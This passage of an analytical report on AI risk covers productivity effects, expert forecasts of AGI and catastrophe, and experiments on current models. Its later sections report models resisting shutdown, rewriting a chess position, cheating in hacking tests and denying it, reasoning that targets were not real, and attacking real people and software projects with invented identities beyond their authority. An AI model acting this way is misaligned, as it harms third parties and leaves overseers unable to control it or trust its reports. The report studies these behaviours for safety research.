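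Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on early experiments with language models, and agents may now be able to do more tasks at a lower cost. But even if both the share of tasks AI performs and the saving per task were doubled, productivity would rise by only about 2.6 per cent over ten years. A transformative effect would require far larger inputs, or effects that the calculation leaves out, such as faster scientific discovery.

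Evidence from 2026 also points to modest effects so far. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

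In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to explain why AI's economic effects lag behind its capability. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Their main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely showed in productivity statistics. Factories became more productive only when their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

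Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades. They note that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, a health software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

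They conclude that the speed of technical progress matters little in itself, because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment. This is a good argument against expecting sudden changes across the economy. It is less persuasive about loss of control, because a single laboratory or attacker could run a dangerous system while most firms were still using AI for simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased. Surveys of business adoption would therefore not count them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

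Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a failure by an inconspicuous user could conceivably lead to catastrophe, for example if an agent escaped and copied itself. They treat this as a separate problem of misaligned goals, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, so their thesis is compatible with a good deal of safety work. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can wait for measured effects on jobs and productivity before adjusting workforce policy, but should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do.

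### If progress stops

Extrapolation cannot rule out a plateau, because growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped curve, and the early part of that curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. METR does not fit such a curve to its time horizons because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

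On a logistic S-curve, a model at 10 per cent of the ceiling is only 10 per cent below the exponential line that matches the curve's early years. With the time horizon at about a working week, a ceiling of three months and a ceiling of ten years would have produced readings less than 10 per cent apart. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, which is too wide to detect such a small difference. Forecasters who extend the trend therefore have to decide on other grounds whether a ceiling is near.

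Many companies are only beginning to use AI agents, so the number of agents with access to company records, payments and computer code could keep rising for years even if capability stopped improving now. According to iXBT, agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day, up from 0.5. If adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, most of the use of existing AI is still to come.

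A plateau would let engineers study and repair a stable set of faults instead of meeting new ones with every model. But any fault they had not repaired would affect more people as use spread, which would raise *B*, the benefit of preventing harm from systems already in use.

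## Expert surveys and forecasts

Trend lines cannot show whether AI is close to a limit, so several organisations ask people for their judgement. They ask when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The date a person expects does not determine how dangerous they think AI will be. For example, someone can expect superhuman AI in 2030 and think it will be safe.

### When very capable AI might arrive

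The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, launched a standing panel on AI in June 2025. The panel's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also includes superforecasters, whom Good Judgment Inc. chose for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts of AGI under a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If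 that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out a one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If it does arrive, the experts put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these figures by the 80 per cent chance that it arrives this century gives 20, 40 and 60 per cent, so the overall chance passes one half in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people. For a government deciding whether to prepare, the 20 per cent chance by 2039 is more useful than the median.

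AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their forecast for the same question was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

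Much earlier dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise predictions, and from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group's model estimates when an "automated coder" will exist. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project reported that earlier in the year Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had cut his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon such a system would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion would be a burst of very rapid recursive self-improvement.

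The AI Futures date in the table comes from that title, so it may not be a median. The Metaculus dates come from the site's July 2026 list of AGI questions.

| Source | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test, a school maths exam and a video game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
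| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI as defined above | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as defined above | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
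| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute a similar gap in the 2023 survey to the fact that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the question asks when occupations could be automated, whether or not anyone does it. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large.

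Sarma and colleagues note that different wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is two or three times the shift between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Wording also led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport a result. It first said that experts saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later judge progress to have been rapid. A person can expect a quarter of a panel to say so while thinking rapid progress very unlikely. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

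The trend toward earlier forecasts is better supported than any particular date. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from surveys, prediction sites and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and they treat this agreement between independent methods as a strong signal. But the methods are not fully independent, because the people behind them watch the same model releases and read one another's forecasts. Survey results can also shift because different people respond, even if nobody has changed their mind. The largest shift in the AI Impacts series came between 2022 and 2023, when the survey expanded its sample from two publication venues to six, though ChatGPT was also released between those surveys.

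Following the same people over time avoids that problem. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and finds that during 2025 Kokotajlo and two colleagues moved their dates for AGI later. In 2026, Kokotajlo and one of those colleagues, Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier.

### How likely forecasters think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By December 2024 the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, Portfolio reports. Of the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least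 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. These figures include futures in which people survive without power over their own affairs, though news reports often present them as the chance of extinction.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control" advanced AI gave a median of 10 per cent, twice the median for AI advances of every kind. Failure of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different respondents answered each version, but the higher figure suggests that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

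Researchers who give a high estimate of catastrophe do not always want to slow down. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent of researchers preferred faster global progress and 34 per cent slower, while 72 per cent wanted more AI safety research. More of them were seriously worried about AI spreading false information (83 per cent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent). Support for slowing down may have grown since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

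The Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. It first used this measure in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, which rewarded 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause, including war and disease. Superforecasters gave 9 and 1 per cent.

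The Forecasting Research Institute asked its new panel about AI catastrophe in May and June 2026. The overall figures appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg column. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the figures for slow and rapid progress.

| Median chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
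|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2100, the experts' figure was nearly six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about double in 2026. The institute recruited a different panel in 2026, so this does not show that the 2022 experts changed their minds. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, even though only half as much time remained.

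The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent even in the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, they put it at 10 per cent. The forecasters' main reason for the higher figure was that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 per cent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while experts gave 62 per cent. The superforecasters' lower figures for catastrophe therefore reflect doubt that serious harm would grow so large. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panellists expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before deaths reached a tenth of humanity.

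*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also sets a lower threshold of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 specialists. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching that threshold on current trends. They put only five above 10 per cent if society took reasonable, cost-effective precautions. The categories overlap, so their probabilities cannot be added together.

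Few other forecasts address the difference between *p* and *q*, which is what safety work would achieve. But a count of risks that drop below 10 per cent does not show how far each one drops, and nearly all the participants already worked on AI risk.

The highest figures come from people inside the laboratories. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the campaign group Palisade Research, which acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative, with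 too many members of safety teams.

### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters still disagree

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

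The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point, and neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

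The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics mainly doubted that AI could destroy civilisation within this century. This disagreement about timing still matters a lot for decisions about safety work, because a slower danger leaves later generations time to deal with it.

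### How far the forecasts can be trusted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. That result gives no reason to prefer either group's view of catastrophe. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

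The newer panel has made the same kind of error. In spring 2026, its median expert expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate recently reported for METR's tests, it would reach eight hours within about five months of that measurement. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

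These misses are a reason to plan for earlier dates than the medians, at least for abilities that tests can measure. They are little help in judging forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody can build a track record on events that have not happened. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each time the danger arises, there is a 37 per cent chance that a hundred separate occasions will all pass safely. If the chance is 0.1 per cent each time, that figure rises to 90 per cent. A hundred safe occasions would therefore only weakly favour the lower risk, and there have not yet been any involving superhuman AI.

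Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to small probabilities. Tournaments commonly score a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 50 per cent, a forecast of 60 per cent adds 0.01 to the penalty on average. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, a forecast of 1 per cent adds only about 0.00008, although it is ten times too high. A person can therefore score well enough to become a superforecaster while regularly making errors of that size.

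Results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. Worried people may have been keener to take part, which would raise the estimates of danger. But Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

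Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a similar question about extinction beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent.

Sarma and colleagues rate three inputs to forecasts as having real predictive value: trends in computing power, which follow from hardware economics; capital investment, because investors risk their own money; and scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. They regard the methods for turning these inputs into a date for AGI as immature, with few resolved forecasts and little independent checking of influential models. All three inputs concern how quickly capability may grow, so a forecaster who predicted them correctly would still not know whether people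 would control the resulting systems.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, think governments should give these probabilities no weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of how often similar events have happened or a tested model of how the event comes about. Insurers have the records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither a record nor a model, they argue, so their estimates express only their feelings.

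Some who give high estimates concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

The objection is valid against precise estimates, since the evidence cannot establish whether the chance is 2 or 5 per cent. But an official who leaves the catastrophe out of the calculation because nobody can estimate its probability is in effect treating that probability as zero, and there is no reference class to support that estimate either.

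For many decisions, it is also enough to know whether *p* is above a threshold. Suppose the work would remove a tenth of the danger, and the harm would be 10,000 times the work's cost. The work is then worth doing if *p* is above one in a thousand, so it is worth doing at either 2 or 12 per cent. Every median for 2100 in the table above is at least 20 times that threshold. A reader's reply to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, also argues that extinction chances of 2 and 17 per cent call for very similar policies.

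However, a lower bound on the risk also needs evidence, and that evidence comes from the same people whose estimates Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The claim that the work would remove a tenth of the danger is at least as hard to support. The argument from a lower bound is most persuasive when the work is cheap, because the risk needed to justify it is then so low that only someone nearly certain of safety could reject the argument.

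Another reader points out in a reply to Hanania that some optimistic forecasts may already assume government action. Such a forecast is closer to *q* than to *p*, so it would be a mistake to use it to justify doing nothing. The 2026 panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so it probably expected some protection when it gave its low estimates of catastrophe.

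In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that analysts set out each step from a dangerous capability to actual harm, have trained experts estimate the probability of each step, and account for how one step makes another more likely. Nuclear engineers analyse reactor accidents in a similar way. Touzet and colleagues say that current published estimates mostly measure what models can do, which is only one input to the risk.

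A model of this kind will still leave much uncertainty at first. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and experts put the probability of each between 10 and 50 per cent given the steps before it, the probability of catastrophe is anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and about 3 per cent. But the experts would know which step they disagreed about, and testers can examine some of the steps directly.

### When estimates differ by orders of magnitude

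Individual forecasts vary more widely than the medians suggest. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90 per cent of forecasts for extinction by AI ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding seven people who answered zero. The work in the earlier example would be worth a thousandth of its cost at the bottom of that range and 370 times its cost at the top.

Averaging the two groups' estimates does not settle the matter, because the result depends on the kind of average. An equal-weight arithmetic mean of the concerned group's 20 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, and it would still be 10 per cent if the sceptics said zero. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way anywhere on the scale, is about 1.5 per cent. An expected-value calculation uses the arithmetic mean, so a decision-maker who gives the concerned group a weight of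 only one in twenty still gets about 1 per cent. This is a strong reason not to dismiss a credible minority, but it also means that a few extreme answers from poorly chosen respondents can decide the result.

Forecasts vary so widely that another survey of opinion is unlikely to change a decision, though evidence about a particular step towards catastrophe may. The concerned and sceptical forecasters could not agree on the chance of catastrophe, but they agreed that it would matter whether a system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off, and laboratories can test for those abilities.

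## Experiments on current models

Testers can measure a model's capability (what it can do when asked) or its propensity (what it tends to do unasked). Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, draw this distinction because a system is most worrying when it has both. A model that can break into a network but does so only on instruction may be dangerous if misused, but its operators still control it. Evidence on whether control already fails therefore comes mainly from experiments on propensity, which are harder to do well.

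### Criticism of the early experiments

Summerfield and his co-authors work at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models. They reviewed research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers treated such moments as proof that apes could learn language until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Funding for the research collapsed after he published.

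Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the scheming research. It relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models as if they had beliefs and intentions. In one often repeated story, GPT-4 tried to deceive a gig worker by posing as a blind person. Retellings usually leave out that a researcher suggested the gig-work site and did the web browsing for the model. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the experimenters had written the story so that the model had no other way to reach its goal.

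Some results held up despite the criticism. A study of cheating at chess counted some moves that were merely odd as hacking, but Summerfield and colleagues accepted its finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games.

Summerfield and colleagues objected to experiments on shutdown because the instructions conflicted. Researchers at Palisade Research had told models to solve a series of maths problems and then, partway through, to let themselves be shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues thought this was no more sinister than a model wavering between two desserts because it was told to recommend one and then learned that the other was better.

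Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested that explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* When they told the models that the shutdown order took priority over the maths, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then ran a wider set of tests in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Palisade agreed that the wording made a large difference, but found that some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to, in as many as 97 per cent of runs.

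Neither side showed that a model wants to survive, and control doesn't depend on whether one does. An operator needs the stop order to work. If it works only when it is phrased carefully, control is weak, because people often give vague or conflicting instructions. But better wording is also one of the easiest fixes.

### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI compared two OpenAI models before and after training them to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 sets of tests that differed from the training material and covered more than 180 situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini.

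After the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness affected behaviour, and that covert actions were rarer when the reasoning mentioned a test than when it did not. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how large that part could be. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises and otherwise breaks the rules at a rate *u*. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of

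(1 − *r*) × *u*.

If the measured rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent only because the trained o3 recognised tests, it must have recognised at least 97 per cent of them. That seems unlikely, so the training probably reduced the underlying rate. But if o3 recognised half the tests, its true rate would be twice the measured one. Researchers cannot use the model's written reasoning alone to determine what share of tests it recognised, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

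### Rule-breaking in routine tests

In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers tests of hacking skill in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. The model may hack only within set limits, and AISI counted any step outside them as cheating. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat. A second AI model checked each run for violations.

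All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so chance could have moved it about three points either way, and the differences among the three OpenAI models could also be due to chance. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because its monitoring model may have missed some cases.

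Many of the violations were small, such as searching the internet for a solution. In a more serious case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. It did no damage.

AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that how companies train a model strongly affects how often it cheats. But it tested only five models from two companies, too few to rule one out. The study gives stronger evidence that cheating is hard to detect. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the violation. In some cases it included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action.

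These tests avoid one of Summerfield's criticisms, because AISI designed them to measure skill, not to tempt a model into misbehaving. But hacking well involves looking for routes that nobody intended, so the rates may be higher than for an agent that books travel or sorts invoices.

### The runs with live internet access

Later in July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. To find out the most the models could do, it also switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. The breakdown below also draws on Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

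| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

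Nine runs out of 43 is 21 per cent, but a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate between about 11 and 35 per cent. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts in public that later agents found and used. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence too. They had about nine runs each, and a model that exceeded its authority in one run out of five would still have a 13 per cent chance of not doing so in nine runs.

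AISI accepts that its choices in setting up the test helped make the behaviour possible, but points out that the developers do not sell the models in this configuration. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the institute as having "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution.

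These conditions explain only part of what happened. In some runs, the agent exceeded its authority even though it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The absence of a filter cannot explain why a model attempted an action, because a filter only blocks actions that a model attempts. The runs are therefore evidence of how the models behave, but they provide little evidence of how often an attempt would succeed against a commercial product's full safeguards.

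AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence in trying to complete their assigned task, with deception emerging as a by-product. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". It resembles Wiener's bottle factory, which also kept pursuing its stated purpose beyond what its owner wanted.

The episode was a small, temporary loss of control. AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of raising the alarm, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. They found it through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked.

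### Whether the model took its targets to be real

The episode would be less worrying if the agents had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether they had, using simulated copies of the original challenge for AISI. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm.

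Mythos 5's written reasoning often treated the targets as simulated, but its reasons were unsound. When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

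All of Mythos 5's unsound reasoning about whether its targets were real favoured the conclusion that they were not. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", a kind of language that Summerfield and colleagues, at the same institute, had warned against. A less loaded explanation is that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, so reasoning that allowed it to finish was more likely to earn the reward. Either way, a supervisor who relied on the model's stated reasons would have been misled.

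Anthropic restarted the most serious run from a fixed point with Mythos 5 and three other models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, and the others did so in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This comparison is better controlled than the original runs because every model started from a similar position. However, 83 per cent is not the rate for the whole task, since few runs would reach that position.

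Newer models behaved better in the investigations. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Apollo Research and OpenAI also had difficulty telling these explanations apart a year earlier.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

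AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time entirely in simulation but again without cyber classifiers. It measured how often models carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

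AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target elsewhere on the internet, whereas clear wording had removed the unwanted behaviour in Google DeepMind's shutdown test. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Under ordinary supervision, a human might have refused permission and prevented some of these attacks.

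OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be accurate if OpenAI's training removed the kinds of failure its tests covered but left others. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

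Using a simulation could have made AISI's figure too high or too low. A model that detects a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because someone is probably watching. AISI considers this the study's main limitation. It also used earlier incidents to decide what to look for, and it considers detecting entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem.

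### If progress stops, and if it continues

The experiments show that some current models exceed their authority in tests, and that training changes how often they do. These tests cannot show how often it happens in ordinary use, where the tasks are different and the filters are usually on. AISI reported in August that it had seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

If capability plateaus, developers could probably remove many of these faults with clear instructions and further training, judging by the shutdown and covert-action results. The problems in the live-internet runs seem to have equally ordinary remedies. AISI has since limited its agents' internet access and begun to introduce monitoring that can block their actions as they happen. But wider use would offset some of the gain. If training cut the rate of covert actions thirtyfold, as it did for o3, and companies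 then gave agents thirty times as much work, there would be as many covert actions as before.

If AI progresses rapidly, each failure could do more damage even if the failure rate stayed the same. In December 2026, AISI published results from a hardened simulation of a company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the time needed fell from 43 hours to 15.

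These models were doing what AISI had asked, so the result is evidence only of their capability. The simulated company also had no security staff, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections. But a model that can take over such a network could do far more harm by exceeding its authority than one that can only look up an answer online.

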